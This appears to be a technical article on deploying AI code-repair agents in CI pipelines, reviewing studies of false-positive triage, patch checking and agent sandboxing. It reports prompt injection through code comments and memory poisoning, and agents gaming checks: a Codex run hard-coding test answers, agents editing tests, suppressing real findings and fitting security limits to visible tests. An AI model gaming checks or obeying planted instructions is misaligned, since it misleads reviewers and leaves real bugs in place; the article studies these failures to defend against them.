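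The newer feature for upgrading dependencies fits this approach. The agent changes what the project downloads, but SonarQube's analysis supplies the version number, so the model can't make one up.

### Masked comments

A model reads instructions and code as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction that someone has planted in the code. Mirchev and colleagues treat a customer's codebase as a low-trust source and note that comments could contain such instructions. They hardened the agent's prompts and also mask the comments. Before the agent starts searching, its software replaces the contents of every comment with a unique placeholder. It restores the originals before SonarQube scans the patch and before a developer sees it. Masking reduces the risk but does not remove it, because the model still reads everything else in the file.

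They acknowledge a drawback to keeping the agent from reading comments. SonarQube has rules that flag comments containing `TODO` or `FIXME`, which mark unfinished work. Without the comment, the agent has little chance of finishing the work, so they stopped it from taking on these findings. In the PDF.js demonstration, the `TODO` findings stayed with the developer.

A larger cost, which they do not discuss, is that comments are one of the few places where programmers write down what a function is for. Suppose the payment program that replays old records had contained a comment about missing accounts:

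```java
// What the developer wrote:
// Closed accounts are normal in a replay. Skip them.
a.credit(amount);

// What the model sees:
// ACR-7c482371-...
a.credit(amount);
```

Without the comment, the agent has to guess which patch is correct. Masking can also leave comments out of date. If the agent changes a function to raise an error instead of returning `null`, it cannot correct a masked comment that still describes the `null` return. Reviewers should therefore read the comments around a patch even when the patch doesn't change them.

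If only a company's own developers can write to its code, the company might reasonably decide that the comments are more useful than the protection gained by masking them. An open-source project that accepts changes from strangers has more reason to mask comments.

### No memory between runs

Mirchev and colleagues gave the Sonar agent no memory because someone could plant false information in it that would mislead later runs. The agent ignores developers' comments for a similar reason.

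The drawback is that the agent can't learn from a rejection. If a reviewer turns down a patch because the project has its own way of handling errors, the agent may propose the same patch the following week. It also has to rediscover the same context every time.

General agents can use a file of standing instructions to carry information from one run to the next. Claude Code reads one called `CLAUDE.md`, which Anthropic advises users to keep concise and focused. If people review every change to that file, they control what carries over, which is safer than letting the agent write its own notes.

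The agent has no memory, so its experience does not change its behaviour. This helps a company calibrate its trust, because an error rate it measured in March should still apply in June if the model, the workflow and the kind of code have stayed the same.

### Alerts without customer code

SonarSource's engineers need to know when the agent misbehaves, but standard security practice prevents them from logging customers' code or how it influences the agent, so they log the agent's actions instead. Because the agent can take only certain actions, they could write rules that alert them to abnormal behaviour. Mirchev and colleagues do not publish the rules, but a plausible one would flag a run that makes hundreds of searches to fix one unused variable.

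Confining the agent also helps with monitoring. An engineer can learn something from "searched for a method in a class" even with the names removed, but almost nothing from "ran a shell command" without reading the command, which may itself contain customer code.

Without the code, an engineer who receives an alert can see what the agent did but may be unable to find out why. A run that looks normal but produces a wrong patch also triggers no alert. Normal behavior varies by model, since some models search more than others. The agent now supports seven models from two makers, so SonarSource would need to adjust any threshold on the number of searches for each model.

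### Why approval prompts do not suit CI

Many coding agents ask a person before they act. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. An unattended CI job has nobody to respond, so a permission prompt would stall the job or make it fail. Mirchev and colleagues ruled out such prompts for their agent because it works autonomously.

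Even when a developer is there to answer each prompt, they may stop reading the commands after approving forty harmless ones. Anthropic calls this prompt fatigue and lets users approve frequently used safe commands in advance.

When a script starts a current version of Claude Code without an interactive session, the program denies any action that would need approval unless the company has already allowed it. The company could, for example, allow only file edits and the project's test command. It can also write rules that forbid specific tools, and these apply even in the mode that skips approval prompts.

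However, allowing a build or test command also allows whatever the project's build files specify, and the agent may have edited those files. A company therefore also needs to limit what a command can access after it starts.

Claude Code also has an auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of a person. The reviewing model blocks actions that go beyond the request, involve unfamiliar infrastructure or appear to follow hostile text the agent has read. If the review runs on Anthropic's server and returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

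A company that runs Claude Code in a CI job should set the mode explicitly so that an update can't change what the agent may do. Before version 2.1.302, some unattended runs could start in auto mode, but they now start in Manual mode by default. Unattended runs also skip the trust prompt for codebases that Claude Code has not opened before, so someone has to decide whether to trust each repository when choosing which ones the job covers.

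### Credentials and protected branches

An agent's credentials limit the damage it can do to other systems. According to Sonar, its agent's GitHub app requires read and write access to code and pull requests, and read-only access to metadata and GitHub's issue tracker. When Claude Code runs in GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, it also needs write access to the issue tracker so that it can reply there, according to Anthropic.

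Write access to a repository's code isn't limited to one branch, so a company needs branch protection to keep the agent from changing the main branch directly. The code host then blocks changes to that branch until they meet conditions such as a successful build and the required reviews. The Sonar agent pushes its fixes to a new branch and opens a pull request, which has to meet the same conditions as a developer's. Sonar notes that the company's settings determine whether the rules bind repository administrators, so an agent should never run with an administrator's credentials.

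Developers' working branches often have no protection. Sonar states that its agent never commits directly to a developer's branch, but this limit comes from Sonar's software, not from the agent's permissions, which would allow such a commit.

The hosted version of Claude Code enforces the limit from outside the agent. As Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains, the sandbox contains only a special credential that works with a proxy. When the agent pushes code, the proxy checks the credential and confirms that the push goes to the configured branch. If both checks pass, the proxy attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request. The agent never holds the real token, so it can't leak it or use it elsewhere. A company that runs the agent on its own infrastructure has to set up this protection itself.

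### Limits on network access, time and spending

Network limits restrict where an agent can send code and what it can download. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes a sandbox for agents in CI that intercepts each network request and compares its destination with a list of approved domains. If the CI machine can't create the sandbox, the agent runs without it by default. A company that relies on this protection should change the settings to make the sandbox mandatory. Otherwise, jobs on a misconfigured machine will run without the network limits and still succeed.

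The list of approved domains also needs protection. According to GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows*, each project keeps its network policy in a file in the repository that the agent edits. Branch protection and merge approval cover the file, so the agent could propose a looser policy but could not put it into effect alone.

Strict network limits break some builds. *VulnBump* blocked GitHub so that the agents could not look up the real fixes, but left package registries reachable because the projects need them. It had to exempt two projects from the GitHub block because they download files from there during setup.

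An agent can also run for too long or cost too much without doing anything dangerous. For Claude Code in GitHub Actions, Anthropic recommends limiting the number of turns, the running time of the whole job and the number of jobs that run in parallel. LinuxJedi's *When the docs fall short* describes another option, `--max-budget-usd`, which caps spending on an unattended run. It makes sense to let the job push its work only at the end, so that a run that hits a limit doesn't leave a partial repair behind.

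The Sonar agent bills model usage to the customer's own account with the provider. It limits its repair rounds and does not start on a pull request that introduces more than 20 findings. That is a low limit for a system that Mirchev and colleagues designed to handle scans that report hundreds, and it leaves developers to deal with the largest failures themselves. For scheduled work on old findings, a company can also make the agent pause when it has a certain number of pull requests open, so that it doesn't produce patches faster than people can review them.

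## Checking that the finding is real

A repair agent that stays within its limits can still break working code by repairing a false positive, because any change to correct code risks making it wrong. So a person or a tool has to decide whether a finding is real before the agent writes a patch.

Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *CodeCureAgent*, give an example from Nukkit, a game server written in Java. SonarQube reported that a private field was unused and advised removing it:

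```java
@Value                                  // Lombok generates a constructor and getters
public class EnchantOptionData {
    private final String enchantName;   // finding: unused private field
}

// elsewhere in the same file
new EnchantOptionData(..., enchantName, ...)   // calls the generated constructor
```

Lombok is a library that generates routine code while the program compiles. Here it generates a constructor that takes a value for each field, and methods that return those values. SonarQube did not account for the generated code, so it found no use of `enchantName`. If the agent removes the field, the constructor loses a parameter and the call at the bottom no longer matches it.

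The build would catch that mistake, but an agent that keeps editing until the build passes might then delete the argument from the call as well. The program could compile again, but it would be missing the names of its enchantments.

Other rules have the same problem. Joos and colleagues' dataset includes 62 findings that the rule-based fixer Sorald supports, and in six of them, following the rule would have broken the code. SonarQube has recognised the Lombok case since version 10.6, so updating the analyser takes little effort and removes some false positives before an agent looks at the rest.

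### How CodeCureAgent classifies a finding

CodeCureAgent divides the work between two agents. One decides whether the finding is real, and the other then writes a patch for a real finding or a suppression for a false one. Classification works as follows:

1. The system gives the model the finding, including the rule, the message, the file and the line.
2. The model picks a tool. It can read the rule's documentation, read lines of code, search for a pattern, or look up where the project defines or uses a name. The system runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and asks the model for its next step, for up to 20 rounds.
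3. The model answers three yes-or-no questions and gives reasons from the code. Does the rule really apply here? Might the developer have broken it on purpose? Can the agent fix the problem without breaking existing functionality?
4. The model gives a verdict and explains it.

In one case, SonarQube reported that a method passed two version numbers in the wrong order. The method tests whether one version is newer by calling an "is older" comparison with the arguments swapped. The agent treated the swap as possibly deliberate, looked up every use of both methods, and correctly dismissed the finding.

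The last two questions stretch the meaning of "false positive" because they can apply to real problems. A developer can break a rule on purpose and still leave a security hole, and a real vulnerability may be impossible to fix without breaking something that customers use. A company would do better to distinguish "the problem does not exist" from "the problem exists and we accept it", and to let only a person give the second verdict.

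Joos and colleagues ran the system on 1,000 SonarQube findings from 106 Java projects, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. One of the researchers then inspected 291 findings, one for each rule in the dataset.

| Agent's verdict | All findings | Inspected | Verdict correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 696 | 191 | 186 (97.4%) |
| False positive | 304 (30.4%) | 100 | 81 (81.0%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 291 | 267 (91.8%) |

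The overall accuracy of 91.8% is less impressive than it looks, because the inspector judged 205 of the 291 findings to be real, and a system that called every finding real would have been right 70% of the time. Of the 24 wrong verdicts, 19 dismissed a real finding. In 11 of the 24, the verdict contradicted evidence the model had already gathered. In another 11, the model had too little information, mostly because the rule's documentation was poor.

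The inspector also read the agent's reasoning while judging each verdict, which may have made the inspector more likely to agree. The results provide little evidence about security, since only 12 of the 1,000 findings were vulnerabilities.

### Why a wrong suppression is harder to notice

Suppressing a real problem is a harder mistake to catch than repairing one that does not exist. An unnecessary repair produces a patch that can be tested, and a reviewer can ask why working code had to change. Suppression leaves the program's behavior unchanged, so the build and the tests pass. The new scan is also clean because the suppression turned off the finding.

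CodeCureAgent builds, rescans and tests every change, and 303 of its 304 suppressions passed these checks. So at least 18 of the 19 wrong suppressions in the inspected sample must have passed.

Joos and colleagues consider this tendency fairly harmless, because a missed repair doesn't change what the program does. That is reasonable for their data, where 88% of the findings concerned maintainability. For a security finding, missing the repair is the worse mistake, because an attacker can still exploit the vulnerability. It causes no symptoms, and no later report will include the finding that would have led someone to it.

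Companies still have good reason to want findings dismissed automatically. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study at the Chinese technology company Tencent, examined 433 findings of three common bug types, and 328 of them were false. Developers spent 10 to 20 minutes inspecting each finding.

Suppose an agent dismisses 100 findings that would each have taken a developer 15 minutes. The company saves 25 hours. If 19 of the dismissals are wrong, as in CodeCureAgent's sample, the company breaks even when each wrong dismissal does about 1.3 hours' worth of damage. Missing a repeated text string probably does less damage than that, while missing an injection flaw in payment code could do thousands of times more. So it makes sense to let an agent suppress some kinds of finding and only recommend a suppression for others. An agent that is unsure can leave the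 finding open for a developer to inspect.

### What a suppression should record

SonarQube offers two ways to suppress a finding in Java code. A `//NOSONAR` comment silences every finding on its line, including a security finding that a later edit introduces there. A `@SuppressWarnings` annotation names a single rule but covers the whole class or method below it, including code that someone adds next year. Joos and colleagues told their agent to prefer the comment for that reason. Java also allows the annotation on a single field, which avoids both drawbacks:

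```java
// False positive: Lombok's @Value generates a constructor that uses this field.
// Checked: without the field, the call in addEnchantOption does not compile.
// Remove this suppression after the upgrade to SonarQube 10.6.
@SuppressWarnings("java:S1068")
private final String enchantName;
```

The comment includes a fact about the code that a reviewer can confirm in a minute, unlike "intended behaviour". It also describes the check that someone ran and when later developers can remove the suppression. The pull request should record who approved the suppression. For a security finding, the approver should be able to judge whether the stated fact rules out an attack.

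A pipeline can easily detect new suppressions in a patch because they use fixed keywords. It can then send that patch to a person even if it merges the agent's other patches automatically.

### Repeated runs and a consistency check

A model's verdict can change from one run to the next, so a simple safeguard is to run it more than once. Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this in *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*. Their consistency check compares the verdicts from several runs, while their reasoning evaluation has the model read the reasoning from each run and choose a verdict.

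The evaluation used three collections of test programs: Juliet, small programs with known flaws; SV-COMP, from a competition for verification tools; and FormAI, programs written by a language model. Three mid-tier models flagged at least 98% of the real bugs and dismissed at least 94.8% of the false positives in every collection. The consistency check alone was enough on Juliet and SV-COMP, but FormAI required both methods.

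At those rates, an agent working through Tencent's 433 findings would dismiss about 311 false positives and 2 real bugs. However, Klieber and colleagues found that one model, o4-mini, could often identify Juliet programs even after they had removed identifying details, so it may have remembered some answers from training. They therefore base their general claims mainly on FormAI, where they had labelled the findings themselves and had not published the labels.

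Repetition removes errors that vary between runs, but not errors that the model makes every time, for example because a rule's documentation is misleading. Agreement among five runs is much weaker evidence than agreement among five reviewers, because every run uses the same model.

Klieber and colleagues also had the model write programs that trigger the reported flaw. A validity check rejected every program written for a false positive, so a valid trigger is strong evidence that a finding is real. The lack of a valid trigger is much weaker evidence that a finding is false, because the model may have failed to find the right input.

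### Requiring program analysis before dropping a finding

One harmful execution is enough to confirm a bug, but dismissing a finding means ruling out all of them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, built a system called EVIDENT around this difference. They begin with a bug in an Android audio driver that both an earlier language-model filter and human reviewers had missed. In simplified form:

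```c
if (value > 16) return -EINVAL;   // value: a 64-bit number from the user
int n = value;                    // n keeps only the lowest 32 bits
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = ...;               // items has 16 elements, numbered 0 to 15
```

The check on the top line doesn't always keep the loop inside the array. A user can supply −4,294,967,279, which passes because it is less than 16. Its lowest 32 bits equal 17, so the loop runs one step too far and writes to `items[16]`.

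The precise analyser Frama-C/Eva can follow every possible value through code like this, but running it on a whole kernel driver is usually impractical. In EVIDENT, a language model writes a harness, a small C program that sets up the state the driver code needs and then calls that code. Eva analyses the harness and determines whether the reported error can occur.

The model might write a harness in which the bug can't happen, for example by making the reasonable assumption that `value` lies between 0 and 16. EVIDENT therefore makes each numeric input cover the full range of its type and checks that the harness does not narrow that range later. It also checks that the analysis reaches the reported line and does not skip earlier steps on the reported path. If a check fails, the model revises the harness. EVIDENT drops a finding only if the harness passes every check and Eva rules out the error.

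Li and colleagues tested it on 200 findings from Android drivers, 40 of them confirmed bugs. They compared it with BugLens, an earlier filter in which the model decides, and with OpenAI's Codex, which could search the whole kernel source. The table gives the results with GPT-5.5.

| Method | False positives dropped (of 160) | Real bugs dropped (of 40) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
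| Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| Codex, told to avoid dropping real bugs | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |
| EVIDENT, but the model makes the final decision | 98 | 4 | 67.0% |

EVIDENT is less accurate than BugLens or Codex but is still the best choice for security findings, because accuracy counts a dropped bug as no worse than an unnecessary inspection. In the bottom row, the model had Eva's result but still dismissed four real bugs, three of them because it reasoned wrongly about C's integer arithmetic. With three other models, EVIDENT dropped between 78 and 98 false positives and again no real bugs.

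These results also show how much lower Klieber and colleagues' 98% may be on harder code. Codex, a capable agent with the full source, dismissed 45% of the real bugs, even though Li and colleagues took the majority verdict from three runs on each finding.

Even with no misses in 40, the true miss rate could be as high as about 7%. Li and colleagues developed their harness checks on the same 200 findings, though with a different model, and they acknowledge that errors outside those checks could hide a bug. EVIDENT covers only C code and certain memory and integer errors. Each finding takes about ten minutes and costs about $0.50 in model use.

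A company can apply the same principle without EVIDENT by asking the model to propose a test that could disprove the finding, then having a tool run it. For the Lombok field, the agent could delete the field in a scratch copy and compile. The compiler error shows which code needs the field, and a reviewer can repeat the check without trusting anything the model wrote. Li and colleagues make the same point about their harnesses, which anyone can inspect and rerun.

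### Confidence scores

A classifier can also estimate the probability that each finding deserves attention and leave the decision to a developer. This helps only if the probabilities are calibrated. For example, about 80% of the findings given a probability of 80% should deserve attention.

*Beyond the Noise* (Ning, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared conventional machine-learning classifiers with Anthropic's Claude models on a dataset of more than 1.2 million findings in Java code. The conventional classifiers included a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The Claude models received at most one example in the prompt. Both had to predict whether a finding was actionable, which is a broader question than whether it is real, since a developer may have no reason to act on a true finding.

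The random forest did best. It scored an actionable finding higher than a non-actionable one about 87% of the time. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.155, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Ning found the language models' scores poorly calibrated and concluded that the models did not justify the much greater computing power they needed.

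She also asked 15 software professionals what they wanted to see beside a score, and all of them said the source code around the finding and an indication of its severity. The random forest relied heavily on historical metadata instead, so its score could be well calibrated without giving a developer any reason to trust it for the code on the screen.

Scores are therefore useful for deciding which findings to inspect first, but they are a poor basis for suppressing findings. If a calibrated classifier gives an injection finding a 5% chance of being real, one in twenty such findings is a real vulnerability, and the developer can't tell which one from the score. Severity has to count as well, which is presumably why the professionals asked for it.

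### How models treat evidence from an analyser

A repair agent starts from an analyser's output, which may be wrong. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured how models respond to such output. They took C and C++ functions from a dataset that pairs vulnerable functions with their patched versions, and asked models whether each function was vulnerable. Most prompts included notes stating which safety checks were present or missing for risky operations, such as array accesses. Liu and Gao varied only these notes, which were either true, true but irrelevant to the flaw, or false.

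In total they ran 16,572 audits on eleven model configurations from four vendors. These are the results for one model, `deepseek-chat`:

| Notes in the prompt | Compared with | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All true notes | No notes | +2 points, not significant |
| True notes about the code that the fix changed | No notes | +6 points, not significant |
| True notes about other code | No notes | None |
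| False assurance that a missing check exists | True notes on the same operations | 75% to 64% |
| False claim that an existing check is missing | True notes on the same operations | 67% to 79% |

True notes barely helped. False assurances made the model miss real vulnerabilities, and four of the seven models Liu and Gao added later lost 13 to 19 points in the same way. False claims that a check was missing did not significantly lower accuracy in any configuration. The model disputed 80% of these claims but only 28% of the false assurances.

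Liu and Gao suggest that a claim that a check is missing leads the model to look for that check, while an assurance gives it a reason to look elsewhere. When they asked `deepseek-chat` to verify each claim in a separate call, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false claims of a missing check. So the model could usually recognize a false assurance when asked to verify it, but often did not check otherwise.

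A static-analysis finding is a claim that something is wrong, so an agent will probably check it against the code, but may reject it too readily. In the separate call, the model rejected 45% of the true statements that a check was missing, but only 2% of the true assurances. CodeCureAgent also tended to dismiss real findings, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

The more dangerous inputs are statements that code is safe. An analyser may report that a value is within bounds, or an earlier step in the agent's own pipeline may have classified a finding as false. CodeCureAgent passes the classifier's explanation to the agent that writes the suppression. That agent can read lines of code but can't search for uses or definitions, so it would have difficulty finding a mistake in the explanation.

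Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points on the original functions, but a repeat on new functions found no significant gain. Verifying the claims in a separate call, then showing the model which ones the code contradicts, worked better. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised `deepseek-chat`'s accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model, `qwen-plus`, gained 6 points, which was not significant.

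Liu and Gao wrote their false notes so that a reader could refute them from the function alone. A real analyser's mistake may depend on code in another file, which would make it harder to catch. If an agent proposes to dismiss a finding because a check elsewhere makes the code safe, a separate call should find that check and quote the line. If the call can't find it, the finding should stay open.

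## Checking that the patch is correct

Once a person or a tool has confirmed that a finding is real, the agent writes a patch, and the pipeline has to check it. CodeCureAgent builds the project, scans the code again and runs the project's existing tests. Joos and colleagues measured what each check contributes by leaving checks out and counting the patches that got through but would have failed the full set:

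| Checks in use | Patches that pass the full set (of 1,000) | Bad patches let through |
|---|---|---|
| Build, rescan and tests | 968 | none, by definition |
| Build and rescan | 961 | 9 |
| Build | 861 | 123 |
| None | 751 | 249 |

By this count, the build stopped 126 bad patches, the rescan another 114 and the tests only 9. The checks also improve the patches, because the agent gets the error messages and tries again. With all three checks, 217 more findings ended with a patch that passed everything than with no checks.

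### The build

If a Java project builds, every name in it exists and every call passes values of the right type. The build doesn't run the program, so it can't show whether the program computes the right result. Many Python and JavaScript projects have no compilation step, so a build establishes even less for them. The Sonar agent leaves the build to CI, so its own checks can miss a call to a nonexistent method.

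A build also covers only the code that takes part in it. In a Java library for communicating with Gerrit, a code-review server, SonarQube objected to a public field that any other class could modify. CodeCureAgent made the field private and added methods for reading and setting it:

```java
public int _number;                  // before

@SerializedName("_number")           // after
private int number;
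// new methods: getNumber() reads the field, setNumber(...) changes it
```

Two other files in the project used the old field, `_number`. The agent updated both, and the project built. But this is a published library, so programs outside the project may also use the field, and this pipeline doesn't build them. One of the two files was a test, which is a warning sign because outside callers will have to make the same edit.

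The `@SerializedName` line is easy to overlook. The library uses another library, Gson, to copy each value in the server's JSON replies into the field of the same name. The agent renamed the field, so without this line Gson would find no match for `_number` and would leave the field at zero. The project would still build and the scan could still be clean, but a test that loads a realistic server reply would catch the mistake.

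### The rescan

A clean rescan shows that the analyser no longer reports the finding and reports nothing new. Joos and colleagues explain that in the Gerrit case, a naive fix would name the methods `get_number` and `set_number` after the field. SonarQube would then report two new findings, because its naming rule expects names such as `getNumber`. The agent would have to try again with the conventional names, which pass.

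A patch moves lines, which can make it hard to tell whether a finding is new. CodeCureAgent matches the lines of the old file to those of the new one. According to Joos and colleagues, this catches every new finding, but it produces some false alarms. If the agent moves a line that already had a finding, the system may count the finding as new and reject the patch.

Mirchev and colleagues learned to separate regressions from what they call follow-on issues, which are new findings in code that the patch had to add. Their example, slightly simplified, starts with a line that runs an expensive function and prints the result:

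```java
System.out.println("Result: " + expensive());   // original: finding

LOG.debug("Result: {}", expensive());            // attempt 1: new finding

if (LOG.isDebugEnabled())                        // attempt 2: clean scan
    LOG.debug("Result: {}", expensive());
```

Attempt 1 fixes the reported problem by replacing the print statement with a logger. SonarQube then reports that the program runs `expensive()` even when debug logging is off. This is a follow-on finding rather than a regression, because the line had no logging before. Sonar's repair loop starts another round, as it would for a regression, and the agent adds a check that debug logging is on. The distinction matters more to the engineers who measure the agent, because if they count every new finding as a regression, an agent halfway through a reasonable repair looks like one that breaks code.

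However, attempt 2 also changes what the program does. The original line always ran `expensive()`, while the new code runs it only when debug logging is on, and production systems often have it off. If `expensive()` also saves a record, those systems will stop saving it, even though the scan is clean.

Joos and colleagues call a patch "plausible" if it passes the build, the rescan and the tests. Mirchev and colleagues require only a syntax check and the rescan, so a patch that clears one finding out of five and doesn't compile could qualify. Before comparing two products by their share of plausible patches, a company should find out which checks each vendor ran.

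### The existing tests

If the existing tests pass, the program still behaves as expected in the cases they cover, which often don't include the one the finding concerns.

OpenTripPlanner, an open-source journey planner, unpacked archive files without limiting how large the contents could become. An attacker can exploit this with a zip bomb, a small archive that expands enormously. CodeCureAgent added limits on the archive's size and compression ratio. Two tests then failed because their archives exceeded the ratio limit, so the agent raised the limit and the patch passed.

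The agent chose a security limit based on which files the tests happened to contain. Joos and colleagues present this as a success for feedback from the checks, and the limit does accept the project's own files. But they describe no test that feeds the program a zip bomb, and without one, the tests would also pass if the agent set the limit a thousand times too high.

### How many wrong patches passed every check

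Joos and colleagues report that 96.8% of CodeCureAgent's patches were plausible and 86.3% were correct. These rates cover different sets of findings, so the gap between them is not the share of passing patches that were wrong:

| | Findings | Plausible | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 1,000 | 968 (96.8%) | not judged |
| Inspected by hand | 291 | 259 (89.0%) | 251 (86.3%) |

Among the inspected findings, 8 of the 259 plausible patches were wrong, or about 3%. All eight were repairs. Excluding the 81 suppressions, 8 of 178 patches were wrong, or 4.5%.

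A company that merged every patch that passed would accept a higher share of wrong patches than the table shows. The inspector judged a patch only if the agent had classified the finding correctly, so the two right-hand columns leave out the other 24 patches. In 19 of those, the agent suppressed a real problem, and at least 18 of these 19 patches passed every check. Including them brings the total to at least 26 wrong patches out of about 280 that passed, or roughly 9%.

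One of the researchers who built the system judged whether the patches were correct and discussed unclear cases with the others. This researcher read every changed line to see whether it followed the rule's documentation and otherwise preserved the program's behaviour. Someone reading code can easily miss a lost side effect like the one in the logging example, so there may have been more than eight wrong repairs.

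The inspection also helps explain why the tests stopped so few patches. The tests caught 9 bad patches across all 1,000 findings but missed 8 among the 259 plausible patches that somebody inspected, so they probably missed more bad patches overall than they caught.

### Tests that accept wrong patches

The largest studies of this problem use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, an agent writes a patch from a bug report and the project's code, and the benchmark checks the patch with tests the agent has not seen. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened these tests and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the original versions. The patches came from the 30 top-ranked agents at the end of 2025. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches (19.8%), and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

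A language model strengthened the tests, starting from the official fix that the project's developers had merged. It wrote new tests for the bug, then added more to cover untested lines related to the fix. Next, a model wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed the original tests. Whenever one of these also passed the new tests, the model wrote another test to reject it.

The first new tests exposed a wrong patch in 190 tasks, and reaching the remaining lines raised this only to 198. Using deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251. A quality gate that requires tests to run 80% of new code therefore offers limited protection, because a test can run a line without checking that its result is right.

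One task was to fix how Django, a Python web framework, passes a database password to another program. The official fix converts the password to text first, because the operating system accepts only text there. The original test used a text password. Twenty-five patches without the conversion passed that test but failed a new one that used a non-text password. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches and found that 47 had faulty logic and another 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

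The 19.8% probably overstates how many patches were wrong. Tests derived from an official fix can check for details that nobody asked for. Yu and colleagues found and corrected such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks, but some seem to remain. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, used 90 of the Django patches to test model reviewers and rechecked the labels. For 32 of the 55 patches they considered wrong, the bug report may not require what the failing test checks. The password conversion may be a similar case, because Yu and colleagues summarise the task as only changing how Django passes the password. If the sample is typical, fewer than one in ten of the 11,041 patches clearly failed to do what the bug report asked.

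### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents the opposite problem in the same benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. In 82 of them (59.4%), faults in the tests or the task description made the task extremely difficult or impossible to solve. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model had often failed, but the 82 tasks show that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty.

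In one of them, the task was to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs so that it reads type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the developers created as part of their own fix, but the task description never mentions that name. An agent could solve the problem completely with a function called something else, and the tests would fail before checking any of its work.

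OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests check too little.

A company's own tests can have the same faults, because developers usually write a test to check one particular change. In the payment program, for example, an old test might check for the general error that Java raises when code uses `null`. The correct patch raises `UnknownAccount` instead, so it would fail the test. A developer would probably recognise that the test is outdated, but an agent that keeps trying until the tests pass might bring back the general error or edit the test.

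### Patches that fit only the visible tests

When an agent can see the tests and try repeatedly, it may produce code that passes them without doing what it is supposed to do. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having agents write 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents received a specification and visible tests that each checked one feature. A second set of tests, hidden from the agents, combined the same features in ways the specification required.

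The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often far fewer of the hidden ones. The most extreme case was a C compiler by OpenAI's Codex. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, where its own "compiler" looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run selected versions by their visible score, so it discarded the real compiler.

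Deliberate exploits were rare, although Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between the two scores reward hacking. More often, the agent built features that worked separately but failed together, a mistake an inexperienced programmer could make without trying to cheat. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its code for grouping results could not find columns that its code for joining tables had added.

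Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one. The study included GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models may do better. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps, but most repairs change only a few lines, so an agent has fewer chances to make this kind of mistake.

Repair agents also retry, however, and in Zhao and colleagues' experiments more attempts did not reliably close the gap. CodeCureAgent proposed an average of about 1.5 patches for each finding it resolved and about 14 for each one it did not. Passing on the first attempt is better evidence that a patch is correct than passing on the tenth, because the agent may have shaped the later patch around the checks, as with the zip limit. A pipeline can record the number of attempts and send patches that needed many to a human reviewer.

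### Edits to the tests and the analyser's settings

An agent with permission to edit tests can also make them pass by changing what they check. CodeCureAgent has this permission so that it can correct tests that expect the wrong thing. In one project, it changed the line endings in a program's performance figures from a fixed `\n` to `%n`, which uses the operating system's line ending. A test that simulates Windows then failed because it expected `\n`, so the agent edited the test to accept either line ending.

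Joos and colleagues count this as correcting a faulty test, but the test may have been right. If another program collects these figures and expects `\n`, the patch breaks that program on Windows, and the edited test can no longer reveal the problem.

Reading an agent's work is not a reliable way to find such edits. Zhao and colleagues cite TRACE, a benchmark of 517 recorded agent runs, in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the exploits. A pipeline can catch most edits to its checks mechanically:

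1. Take the production code from the patch, but the tests, build files, CI configuration and analyser settings from the main branch.
2. Build, scan and run the tests. Confirm that as many tests ran as on the main branch, since an agent can also make a test skip itself.
3. Repeat the run with the agent's edits to those files included.
4. If the two runs give different results, show the edits to a person separately from the rest of the patch.

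In the line-ending case, the original test fails in step 2, and a person has to find out whether anything depends on `\n`. In the Gerrit case, the original test doesn't compile because it uses a field that no longer exists, which alerts the reviewer to the changed interface. Either patch may still be acceptable, but the agent no longer decides this alone.

Republic World's *AI-Generated Code Has a Testing Problem. Here's How to Address It* also recommends looking closely at mocks, which stand in for real services during a test. The article has no data of its own, but the advice is sensible. If an agent replaces the service that checks permissions with a mock that always grants them, every test of permissions passes.

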